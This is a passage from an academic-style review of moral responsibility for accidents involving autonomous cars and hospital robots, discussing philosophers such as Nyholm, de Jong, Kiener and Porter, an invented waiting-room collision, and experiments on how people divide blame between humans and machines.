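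Contissa and colleagues defend the dial partly by comparing the excuses available to a driver and a programmer. A driver who stays on course to save his own life, and so kills several pedestrians, may be able to plead necessity. A programmer who decides in advance that the car should do this is in no danger and has chosen that many people should die rather than one. With the dial, the passenger, whose life is at stake, makes the decision instead. When the passenger is safe and the choice is only between several pedestrians and one passer-by, the dial has no effect and the car should minimise deaths. A passenger who favours himself might still have to pay damages, and would probably face a higher insurance premium.

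Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 for a single mandatory ethics setting for self-driving cars. According to Contissa and colleagues' summary, they held that personal settings would produce results society does not want, while a setting that minimises the risk of harm would be in everyone's considered interest, even though it would sometimes sacrifice a car's own occupants.

Letting owners choose their cars' settings could leave everyone worse off. Suppose two neighbours each own a car and each often walks. If one of them chooses the egoistic setting, his own risk falls by one unit and his neighbour's rises by three. Each is therefore safer choosing the egoistic setting, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, each is two units worse off than if both had chosen the impartial one. Neither can avoid this outcome alone, but a rule requiring both to use the impartial setting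 would make both safer.

Surveys suggest that the problem could arise in practice. In three online surveys in 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of regulation that would require cars to minimise deaths. Contissa and colleagues use this finding to argue against a mandatory setting, since if people refuse to buy impartial cars, they will keep driving themselves, and everyone may lose the safety that automation could bring. However, the surveys asked about hypothetical cars, and people often get used to rules they say they dislike.

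The case for a mandatory setting seems stronger where strangers bear the risk. A pedestrian cannot change the setting, did not choose the car and gains nothing from its egoistic setting. The plea of necessity is also less persuasive for a passenger who chose that setting calmly at home than for a driver who has half a second to react. Jason Millar argues that owners, rather than designers, should keep responsibility for the moral choices that a car carries out. His argument is more convincing for choices that affect only the people inside, such as whether to take a bumpy short cut. In the terms of this section, protection for third parties belongs among the limits, and owners can choose the manner within them.

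The emphasis on dilemmas about whom to kill, which a car may never face, can distract from choices it makes many times a day, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

### When patient, family and hospital disagree

A care robot may have to choose between people who all want what is best for the same patient. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), an article and reader poll by the think tank Open Roboethics initiative, points out that the buyer may be the patient, a hospital that sends the robot home with him, or a relative who wants to keep an eye on him. In an earlier poll about cars, readers who wanted the car to put its passengers first gave ownership as a reason: "I bought the car. It should protect me." The article asks whether ownership should also matter when the person receiving care does not own the robot.

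Owning a robot gives the owner rights over the machine, such as taking it back or lending it to someone else, but no authority over the person it serves. A daughter might buy a robot to fetch things for her 80-year-old father, who has a weak heart. He wants a glass of whisky in the evening, but she has set the robot not to bring alcohol, and the hospital wants it to report what he drinks. If she had paid for a human carer instead, that would not entitle her to decide what her father drinks in his own home, and it is hard to see why paying for a machine should. The slogan about the car also puts too much weight on ownership, since buying a car gives nobody a claim on the safety of pedestrians.

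A more defensible arrangement divides the decisions. The patient chooses the robot's goals and how it pursues them, as long as he understands the danger and it falls mainly on him. The hospital sets limits where its staff have professional duties. For example, the robot must never hand him more than the prescribed dose. The daughter can advise, object, and refuse to pay. If he develops dementia and no longer understands the danger, she may have to decide for him, but she would do so as the guardian of his interests, whether or not the hospital owned the robot.

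The choice of preferences also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. One evening the robot refuses to bring the bottle, and the man climbs on a chair to get it, falls and breaks his hip. The robot worked as the daughter had instructed. The man knew that climbing was risky, so he bears much of the responsibility. But the daughter might have foreseen that a man used to a drink would try to reach it himself, and she owes him an explanation for a limit he never agreed to. The maker might also have foreseen the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a care robot should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop needs to. This robot might have called the daughter when the man fetched the chair.

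When a robot adapts to its user, it is harder to tell whose preference it followed. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish customisation, in which a user explicitly sets how the robot should behave, from adaptation, in which the robot changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings. Customisation makes users and others around them responsible for the configuration, but it takes effort and puts people with little time or technical confidence at a disadvantage. Designers therefore often combine it with adaptation. A robot that does not model the individual user tends to treat everyone as an average person, which may suit a frail man badly.

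Suppose the robot's software detects that the old man argues less when the robot comes close and speaks firmly, so the robot starts doing this every time. One evening it startles him and he stumbles. He never asked the robot to behave this way, and he may have gone quiet out of resignation. It would be wrong to hold him responsible for a "preference" that the software inferred from his silence. The maker is a better candidate because it decided what the software would count as approval.

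Robots can also influence people's preferences. Andriella and colleagues list manipulation and the erosion of autonomy among the risks of personalised robots, and note that people in some studies found robots more persuasive than computers. In healthcare settings, people have followed instructions from a physical robot more readily than from a tablet. A patient might come to want what the robot has been urging him to do. The robot would then follow his wishes perfectly, but it would be doubtful whether those wishes were his own, as it is with a brainwashed person.

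### Is being the principal enough?

A robot's serving someone's goals or preferences is not enough to make that person responsible for what it does. In the corridor example, the software gives weight to the bystander's interests, which makes her one of the robot's principals, yet nobody would blame her if it knocked her down. If some principals are responsible for what a robot does, there must be a further reason. The obvious possibilities are that they set the goal, benefit, or accepted the risk.

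Two invented cases help test these grounds. Nadia takes a driverless taxi and names a pharmacy as her destination. Viktor owns a self-driving car and has chosen an aggressive driving style, so it pulls out sooner and leaves less room when overtaking. Each car hits a cyclist.

Nadia caused the accident only in the sense that the nurse's order caused the visitor's fall. The taxi would not have been in that street if she hadn't chosen to go to a pharmacy, but that choice doesn't explain why it hit someone. It would be different if the trip itself were dangerous, for example if she had sent the car through a street full of marathon runners.

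Viktor chose the car's driving style, and the test for tracking is whether the car would have behaved differently if his preference had been different. If the car would have waited behind the cyclist in the standard style, his choice helped to cause the collision. If a sensor failed and the car would have hit the cyclist in any style, his choice did not contribute, but it might still reveal that he cares more about saving time than about other people's safety. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Gary Watson's term "attributability" for this kind of responsibility, which concerns how far an action reflects a person's values. One might think less of Viktor for his choice without blaming him for an accident that it did not affect.

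Benefit is a weaker ground for blame. Nadia benefits from the ride, but so does the cyclist's own mother if the car is bringing her medicine, and the taxi company probably benefits more than either. At most, benefiting is a reason to help pay compensation for the injury. Benefit matters more when someone gains by shifting danger onto others. Viktor saves a few minutes because cyclists have less room, which makes his choice harder to justify. Gong's proposal, too, counts expected benefit only for people who had prior control.

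People can accept a risk to themselves more easily than a risk to someone else. Nadia accepted that she might be hurt when she got into the taxi, but she could not accept any risk on the cyclist's behalf. She knowingly took part in an activity that sometimes injures people, but so does everyone who takes a bus, and she added no unusual danger. Viktor knowingly added to the danger and, like the user of Nyholm's randomising device, cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which cyclist his car would pass too closely, or when.

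This assumes that Viktor knew what he was choosing. If he chose from a menu of "relaxed", "standard" and "sporty" without being told that "sporty" halved the distance to cyclists, he may have expected only brisker acceleration. Ticking a box to accept the terms and conditions would not change that. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe makers who know the limits of their cars and drivers, yet shift responsibility to the drivers by having them accept such terms. The drivers they describe overestimate both the cars and themselves. The maker programmed the aggressive style, could test it and chose to sell it, so it shares responsibility with Viktor even if he understood the setting, and bears most of the responsibility if he did not.

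Of the three grounds, therefore, authorship matters most, provided that the person's choice shaped the harm and that they knew, or should have known, what it would do. Nadia does not meet this condition at first, but she could during the ride. Suppose she is late and presses a button marked "hurry". She has now chosen part of how the taxi drives, and if it hits the cyclist because it was hurrying, she is partly responsible. Her share is probably small, because a passenger can reasonably assume that a company would not provide a button that makes its cars dangerous.

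## When supervisor, operator and principal are different people

Nyholm's five questions are easiest to use when they all have the same answer. If a woman rides in her own self-driving car, watches the road, can take the wheel at any time and has chosen the driving style, she is the obvious candidate for responsibility if it crashes. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, De Jong (2019) describes an imaginary car for which the answers differ. One person can stop it, another can update its software, a third is best placed to watch it, and it follows the preferences of a fourth.

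Nyholm leaves unresolved a case in which the traveller sets the destination and the car company determines how the car gets there. De Jong sees two collaborations in this case, one between the traveller and the car and one between the programmers and the car. The collaborations have separate goals and perhaps conflicting interests, and no chain of command connects them. Suppose the car crashes on the way to the grocery store simply because of where it was at that moment. The traveller chose the store and the company's software chose the street, but the traveller and the company made no joint decision.

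The objection can be set out in steps:

1. On Nyholm's account, people are responsible for what a robot does because they lead a collaboration with it.
2. One robot can take part in several collaborations at the same time.
3. The people who lead them may not be collaborating with one another, so they are not jointly responsible in the way that partners are.
4. An inquiry can therefore identify all these people and still not know how to divide responsibility among them.
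5. So there may still be a responsibility gap.

De Jong accepts that cars do not act independently of people, and the argument is sound up to the fourth step. The last step does not follow, because being unable to tell whether the traveller or the programmers are more responsible does not show that neither is responsible. The objection also depends on the idea of collaboration, which Köhler gives up. Two neighbours who share a ladder may never speak to each other, but if one leaves it cracked and the other props it against a door, each is responsible for his own carelessness. Cases in which nobody was careless are more difficult.

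### A collision in the waiting room

A second invented accident at the hospital makes the objection more concrete. A nurse sends a robot to fetch antibiotics from the pharmacy. The hospital has hired an outside firm to configure its robots, and the firm has set their top speed at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, because the hospital's order mentioned only service corridors, which are closed to the public. A broken trolley blocks the corridor, and the robot calls for remote assistance. An employee of the robot's maker looks through the robot's cameras, sees a nearly empty waiting room and approves a detour through it. The floor manager there is supposed to watch passing robots and carries a handset with a stop button, but she is helping a man out of his wheelchair. A visitor steps out from behind a pillar, 1.2 metres in front of the robot. It hits her and breaks her ankle.

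The robot takes half a second to react, then slows by one metre per second every second. From 1.5 metres per second, it needs about 1.9 metres to stop. From 0.8 metres per second, a slow walking pace, it would have stopped within about 0.7 metres and missed her.

| What Nyholm's question concerns | Who fits the description | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and control | The floor manager, while the robot was on her floor | Watched it and stopped it |
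| Ability to start, take over or stop | The nurse started it, the remote worker let it continue, and the floor manager could stop it | Cancelled the order, refused the detour or pressed the button |
| Preferences | The nurse wanted the antibiotics, and the hospital's order and the firm's setting determined the speed | Set a lower limit for public rooms |
| Monitoring | The remote worker until he closed the call, then the floor manager | Noticed how fast the robot was going |
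| General understanding | The outside firm and the maker | Warned the hospital about the stopping distance |

Nobody fits every description. Nobody was obviously careless either. The speed was safe in the service corridor, and the detour would have been safe at a lower speed, but the combination was dangerous. The hospital was best placed to think of this, since it dealt with both the firm and the remote-assistance service. But if it had paid for a competent safety review and the reviewers had missed the problem too, it would be hard to say that anyone deserves blame.

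Changing one fact at a time makes the case easier:

- If the firm knew that the robots sometimes took detours through public rooms and kept the single speed limit because it was less work, the firm bears most of the blame.
- If the remote worker could see children playing on the floor and approved the detour to shorten his queue of calls, most of the blame moves to him. His employer shares it if it pays him by the call.
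- If the floor manager saw the robot heading for the visitor, had three seconds and did not press the button, she is partly to blame. She is less so if the hospital had told her that the robots always avoid people.
- If the nurse marked an ordinary order as urgent, knowing that this raised the speed limit, because she wanted to go to lunch, she is partly to blame as well.
- If staff had reported two near misses in that waiting room and the hospital had filed the reports unread, the hospital is mainly to blame.

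These changes barely alter the middle column of the table. The remote worker was the one monitoring the robot, whether the room was empty or full of children. The verdict depends on what each person knew and on duties of care like Köhler's, so de Jong is right that the list alone is not enough to decide who is to blame. In most realistic accidents, though, somebody knew something they should have acted on, and an inquiry that discovers this can usually assign blame.

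### Many hands

There is nothing of that kind to find in the original version of the collision, where the safety review was competent. This is an example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in a 1980 article about public officials. De Jong, following Ibo van de Poel and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, explains that the problem arises when many people take part in an activity and together produce a bad result that none of them directly caused or intended. It is hard to find out what each person contributed and to decide what that contribution implies about their moral responsibility.

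Better records would help only to establish what happened. A complete log of the collision would show that the robot was moving at 1.5 metres per second because of the firm's setting, and that it was in the waiting room because the remote worker had approved the detour. It would not settle whether it was worse for the firm to set a speed unsuitable for a waiting room or for the worker to let a robot set to that speed go through one.

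Philip Pettit has argued that a group can sometimes be responsible when none of its members is. If the hospital had done everything itself, the visitor might be able to hold it responsible as a whole. But the firm, the maker and the hospital are separate organisations joined only by contracts, and no single group acted. De Jong expects such arrangements to be common, because scattered networks of companies often develop the parts and software of self-driving cars. De Jong concedes that the same is true of ordinary cars, but whoever assembles an ordinary car still counts as the main party. That may become less clear as more of the car's behaviour depends on software.

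### The wish for someone to punish

Danaher's retribution gap opens when people want to punish someone for a harm and no suitable target exists. According to de Jong's account of his work, a robot may cause an injury but lacks the beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons that would make it a proper target, and people are generally dissatisfied with blaming something so unlike a human. The programmer may have had no reasonable way to foresee what happened. Danaher's gap can also arise with less advanced machines than Matthias's. A car that can brake, turn and accelerate in a range of surroundings without human help is enough, even if it doesn't rewrite its own rules while in use.

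A possible remedy is command responsibility, under which a person in charge answers for the misdeeds of those below, as a military commander may answer for soldiers. If everyone knew beforehand that the head of the company would answer for its robots, there would always be someone to blame. Danaher sees three difficulties with this, and all of them arise at the hospital if its director is to be the commander:

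- **The blame may not match what she deserves.** She could not have foreseen the collision after a competent review had missed the danger. If the rule is strict, many people will think it unfair to blame her for the full seriousness of the injury. If it makes allowances, she receives only a little blame, and the visitor may feel that it is far too little for a broken ankle.
- **It may discourage useful robots.** A director who expects personal disgrace after any accident may send the robots back, and nurses will spend their time walking to the pharmacy again.
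- **There may be no chain of command.** The nurse and the floor manager work for the director, but the firm's engineers and the remote worker do not. She cannot order them to do anything except through a contract.

There is some evidence against the worry about discouragement. De Jong notes that by 2015 Volvo, Google and Mercedes had announced that they would accept full responsibility for collisions caused by their autonomous cars. Paying damages is easier than accepting moral blame, but the announcements suggest that some makers see a clear rule as good for business.

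Nyholm's approach allows an inquiry to blame several people a little instead of one person a lot, which might seem to avoid the mismatch. De Jong doubts that the small amounts add up to the blame people think the harm calls for. But this assumes that every harm comes with a fixed quantity of blame that somebody has to absorb. If a branch had hit the visitor in a storm, her ankle would be just as badly broken and nobody would be to blame. De Jong deliberately takes no position on whether the desire for retribution is justified. Where it isn't, it is better to explain the accident honestly than to look harder for a culprit.

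The desire can do damage even when it is mistaken. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) cites Danaher for the claim that companies may come to exploit responsibility gaps, and that scapegoating and even vigilantism will increase as a result. At the hospital, the likely scapegoats are the remote worker, whose approval is on record, and the floor manager, who was in the room.

### Kiener: too many people are responsible

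Maximilian Kiener, who worked with Baum on anticipatory oversight, argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, the problem is too much responsibility rather than too little. He relies on strict moral answerability, which requires no fault. In his view, for a person to be answerable for a harm, it is enough that she caused it or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

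Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. Almost everyone would be appalled if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this reaction with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has reason to take the children to the beach but fails to do so should take them the next day or at least apologise, because the reason still applies. Similarly, the driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. He did all that it required, but the child still died, so he should now do the next best thing, which includes telling the parents what happened and assuring them that he took care.

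Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. In one of Kiener's examples, a car speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car then skids because its owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both the engineer and the owner have to answer for it. The size of their contributions may affect how strong each person's duty to answer is, or whom the victim should approach first, but not whether they have that duty.

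The hospital collision has the same structure, except that the contributing factors are a speed and a detour rather than software and tyres. The firm, the hospital and the remote worker all contributed, and all had an obligation to protect people from the robot. The nurse had this obligation too, since Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system should guard against its normal risks. But she could tell the visitor only that she had ordered some antibiotics.

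Kiener's theory is harder to apply to the floor manager. She contributed to the accident by failing to press a button, and Kiener explicitly sets aside responsibility for omissions. This is a serious gap in a theory about robots, because supervisors usually contribute to accidents by failing to act.

Kiener also exempts anyone whose contribution turned out not to be needed. Suppose the hospital's fleet software would have set the same speed if the firm had not. Only the firm must answer for the speed, because the firm caused it and the hospital's software was a backup that never operated. That seems right about who caused the injury, but the visitor would surely want to hear from the hospital too. Kiener could agree that the hospital has to answer for keeping such a backup.

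The argument depends on the premise that an obligation to prevent a harm still binds people who did everything it required. A critic could accept that the lorry driver should visit the parents but deny that this makes him responsible for the death, since decency alone might require the visit. There is also still a gap in blameworthiness, even if someone is answerable for the harm. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. He sees no clear need for blame in a society with a fair practice of making people answer for accidents, except when their answers reveal that somebody was at fault.

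This reply is fairly convincing for the faultless version of the collision. It is less convincing as a general policy, because a company can easily produce polite explanations, and people who expect blame may take more care beforehand.

Kiener admits that abundance also creates a problem, because the visitor cannot realistically demand answers from everyone who contributed, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone might volunteer. A person who says "hold me responsible" gives others permission to single her out, so they do her no injustice by doing so.

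### Goetze: moral entanglement

In 2022 Trystan Goetze offered a different reason for blameless people to take responsibility, which applies above all to computing professionals. Their work and identity are closely tied to what their systems do, a relation Goetze calls moral entanglement. Similarly, a mother whose small son throws a ball through a neighbour's window apologises and pays for the glass, even if she watched him as well as anyone could, because she can't treat his conduct as a stranger's.

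At the hospital, this applies most clearly to the engineers who configured the robot. They exercised their professional skill through it, so an engineer who heard about the broken ankle should feel more concerned than someone who read about it in a newspaper. Entanglement would give the engineers a reason to apologise, help the inquiry and change the speed limit, even though they were not at fault.

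The key premise is that a close enough connection with a harmful thing can create duties without any fault or control. This is plausible for parents, who accept a demanding and lasting role. The best objection is that connections at work are often much weaker. The remote worker may handle forty robots in a shift for a company he joined last month, and he may not identify with any of them. If his duties depend on how he sees himself, he can escape them by not caring. If they depend on his role whatever he feels, then the role explains the duties, and we need an account of what each role requires. Entanglement also gives little help in choosing between the firm's engineers and the maker's, since they could all truthfully say that the robot was partly their creation.

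### Porter: delegating to a proxy

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, bases responsibility on a decision people make before the robot moves. In her view, using an autonomous system means delegating to it. A washing machine does what people specified in advance, whereas a self-driving car takes over decisions its user would otherwise make. Porter calls the people who delegate "principals" and the robot their "proxy". They are called delegators here because they include engineers and regulators, whose own preferences the robot may not serve.

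She finds three levels in the decision to delegate. Engineers "bind" the system by setting its goals and limits and testing it, regulators approve it, and someone hands a task over to it. Three features of delegation explain why the delegators must then answer for the results:

- They start the activity deliberately.
- The robot takes a human being's place in it.
- They authorise the robot to do so, which means that it acts in their name.

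Someone who authorises a substitute has to answer for what it does as if she had done it herself. This holds even if she had no control at the time and could not foresee the harm, because she chose to give up that control, as a drunk driver does. Merely starting something would not make a person responsible for what follows. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

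Having to answer is not yet being to blame. Porter sets a separate and strict test for that. Delegators escape blame only if they meet three conditions:

1. They were not negligent.
2. When they assessed the risk, they considered moral questions as well as probabilities, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit.
3. The purpose of delegating was good enough to justify imposing the risk on others.

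In one of her examples, Jacinta's self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket. Jacinta may have done nothing careless, but she is still partly to blame if she took the car just to enjoy a new toy. She may not be if she chose it because it was safer or polluted less.

Applying this to the hospital means deciding who delegated the task. The nurse handed it over, but Porter later narrows her account to the people who make the final decision at each level, and says that in some settings this may be a manager who adopts the robots as a policy. That points to the hospital's director more than to the nurse. The firm's engineers and whoever approved the robot for hospital use are also delegators. All of them must answer for the broken ankle, but Porter's test could excuse them if the robots free nurses to spend more time with patients, and the patients and visitors who run the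 risk share in this benefit. If the director bought the robots mainly to be photographed with them, she is to blame for the ankle, however careful the safety review was.

This list leaves out the floor manager, who delegated nothing, and the remote worker, who received a decision from the robot rather than delegating one. Porter discusses machines that pass a task to a human, as a self-driving car does when it asks its passenger to take the wheel, and she traces responsibility back to the people behind the machine. She also accepts that a human delegate who knowingly does something wrong shares responsibility with whoever gave the order, so the worker who could see children on the floor is not excused. But she focuses mainly on the people who set a robot to work and says much less about those who watch or help it.

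Porter considers two objections to her view. The first is that responsibility spreads over so many people that a victim will find it meaningless. A mother whose child has been hit takes little comfort from hearing that three groups of professionals are all responsible. Porter replies that only the final decision-makers at each level should count, and that some of them are more responsible than others. The second objection is that her standard demands too much. She answers that the risks justify it, because people have less control over these machines and may not be able to predict how they will go wrong.

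A further objection, which seems stronger, is that Porter's test can make blame depend on private motives. Suppose two hospitals, after equally careful safety reviews, replace hand-pushed trolleys with identical robots that hit fewer visitors. One director wanted to free the nurses' time and the other wanted publicity. If each hospital has one collision, only the second director seems to be to blame under Porter's test, although both made their visitors safer and neither could have foreseen the accident. Her vanity is a reason to think less of her, as Viktor's taste for aggressive driving was when his car's sensor failed, but it doesn't seem to make her more to blame for the injury. The test would be more convincing if it depended on whether a good purpose could justify the risk, whatever the director's motive.

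The premise that authorising a proxy is like acting personally also needs care. If a hospital's human courier knocks a visitor down, people usually ask him for an explanation before they ask his manager. Because a robot cannot give an explanation, people put more questions to those who delegated the task to it. This does not show that the delegators are as responsible as if they had knocked the visitor down themselves.

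### Volunteering to fill the gap

Nyholm has since co-written a paper that accepts responsibility gaps, at least in medicine. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses diagnostic software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but the software, which has a better record than he does, classifies it as benign. He defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. The paper argues that working together with the machine is a reason not to give the radiologist all of the blame. In 2017, by contrast, Nyholm thought there should be no real doubt about the responsibility of the key people.

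Their solution is for the people and organisations involved to take on responsibility voluntarily. What makes it useful for de Jong's problem is that they divide up tasks and not amounts of blame:

| Responsibility that may go unfilled | Who should take it on | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating where errors will occur | The programmers and their company | The firm and the maker look for other rooms where a detour would be dangerous |
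| Explaining the machine's output | The medical institution and its staff | The hospital tells the visitor why a robot came through the waiting room |
| Answering for harm afterwards | The medical institution and its staff | The hospital apologises and helps with her costs |
| Preventing a repetition | The programmers and their company | The firm sets a lower limit for public rooms |

Lang and colleagues choose this division because each task is close to what the party already does, and because it encourages the character they want each party to have. Programmers should be meticulous, and clinicians should be honest with patients. They leave open whether the scheme suits other technologies, but think it may be less plausible for self-driving cars and might work in armies and other settings with a clear organisation. The hospital robot falls between these cases because the nurse and the floor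 manager belong to one organisation, while the firm and the remote worker are outside it and might prefer to say nothing.

Lang and colleagues use Shlomo Cohen's concept of forced supererogation to explain why someone who has done nothing wrong should volunteer to take responsibility. Normally a person can choose a decent middle course between heroism and wrongdoing, but in a forced case there is none. Stepping forward is especially praiseworthy, and failing to do so is wrong but not blameworthy. They think that refusing would be wrong here because everyone involved chose to use a tool that they knew to be opaque and sometimes mistaken, and so chose their ignorance, though not the accident.

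They consider the complaint that this puts the radiologist in a double bind, because he should follow the more accurate software but then has to bear the consequences when it fails. They reply that some situations really are this harsh, and that sharing the burden makes it lighter because no one has to carry it all. The reply is fair to the radiologist as long as the others do their part. But if the firm keeps silent on its lawyer's advice and the floor manager says that she is sorry, people may take her apology as a confession, and a scheme meant to share responsibility would then have shifted it to the person with the least power to prevent the collision.

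The premise about chosen ignorance also has a problem. If choosing an opaque tool is enough to make it wrong to refuse responsibility, these people seem to have been responsible for the consequences already, and accepting responsibility would only acknowledge that. If it is not enough, the visitor has no claim against a firm that declines to take responsibility voluntarily. Lang and colleagues try to take a middle position by calling the refusal wrong but blameless. That may describe how a conscientious doctor feels after such a death, but it gives the visitor little to say to a company that doesn't feel that way.

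The proposal works better if people volunteer before anyone is hurt. When the hospital hires the firm and the remote-assistance service, all three could agree who will explain an accident to the victim, who will investigate it and who will change the settings. Nobody would yet know who will be at fault, so volunteering would not be a confession. They would also have to ask what happens when a robot leaves the service corridors, and might then notice that its speed limit does not change.

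## How people divide blame: experiments and surveys

If a newspaper reported the collision in the waiting room, many readers would first ask about the floor manager, who was there with a stop button. She could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

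### The accidents behind the idea

Two of Elish's main cases happened before self-driving cars were on sale. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators were inferring the water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error.

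In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

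Elish traces part of this pattern to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

She also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians' screens indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the design.

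The Tempe crash fits this timing, since the city's police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. It fits the rest of the definition less well, because the driver, Vasquez, had a working brake and was not watching the road. Elish studied news coverage and official reports of a few striking cases, which cannot establish how often people blame the nearest human too much. Experiments can test this by changing only one fact in a story.

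### Two drivers and one pedestrian

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiments. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver, whose job is to watch the main driver and correct any mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver is correctly staying in lane when the standby driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver should swerve to avoid a pedestrian but doesn't, and the standby driver fails to step in.

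For the first study, the researchers recruited 786 American participants online. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The averages below come from an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*.

| Main driver and standby driver | Only the standby driver errs: main / standby | Both err: main / standby |
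|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
| Human and machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine and human | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine and machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. Participants rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference in blame.

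The table also suggests a correction to Elish's metaphor, because the human did not absorb the machine's share of the blame. A human who shared the car with a machine received about as much blame as one who shared it with another human, but the machine received 11 to 15 points less when its partner was human. Participants excused the machine somewhat when there was also a human to blame, which would still benefit a car maker.

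The gap in blame varied greatly between studies. When both drivers erred, participants in the first two studies blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The gap was about 11 points in a study of 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points in the largest study, which showed such articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That last gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it pointed the same way in 82 per cent of the demographic groups, but the study suggests that the American public blamed the driver and the machine almost equally. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* is an accurate title, but it doesn't indicate how small the gap was in the largest study.

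These experiments test only part of Elish's idea, because both drivers in the stories had a chance to prevent the death. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little chance to prevent the harm.

### Drivers who could do less

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They divided 250 people among five versions of a story in which a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over, and crashes when he doesn't. In one version he has been watching the road. In the other four he is looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

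Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash. They still held him mainly responsible, and rated him about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one. They shifted none of the blame to the car or its manufacturer. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the public's blame doesn't match what drivers can reasonably do.

Participants' blame of the driver who was reading the news does not by itself show a bias, because he had chosen to stop watching the road, as Vasquez had. Their blame of the daydreaming driver is better evidence of one. Keeping one's mind on an uneventful road for a long time is very difficult, yet participants did not blame him significantly less than the driver who was reading.

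A 2026 conference paper, *In the loop, out of sync*, varied the supervisor's role. In its scenario, hospital software wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, with 260 participants, a nurse either had to approve each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part in the decision once the hospital had switched the system on. Participants judged the nurse's responsibility much the same in the first two situations and very differently in the third. The nurse's power to intervene mattered to them, but whether the nurse had to approve every decision seemed to make little difference.

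The second experiment, with 520 participants, added the conditions of tracking and tracing. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible, but their view of the nurse did not change. This is close to what Elish would predict, since evidence of bad design did not reduce the blame placed on the nurse. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. Because the experiment changed tracking and tracing together, it cannot show which of them mattered to participants.

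### Robots that seem to act on their own

In 2006, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, drawing on observations of a hospital delivery robot, found that people gave a robot more credit and blame when it was more autonomous, and gave themselves and their co-workers less. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a later experiment by Furlough and colleagues with a similar result. Participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as the surroundings, but an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. However, Stedtler and Leventi also cite a study in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible.

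If the usual result holds, a maker can influence who gets blamed by how it describes its robot. People may pay less attention to the nurse if a delivery robot is called "fully autonomous" than if it is called "staff-supervised", even if the robot and her powers are the same.

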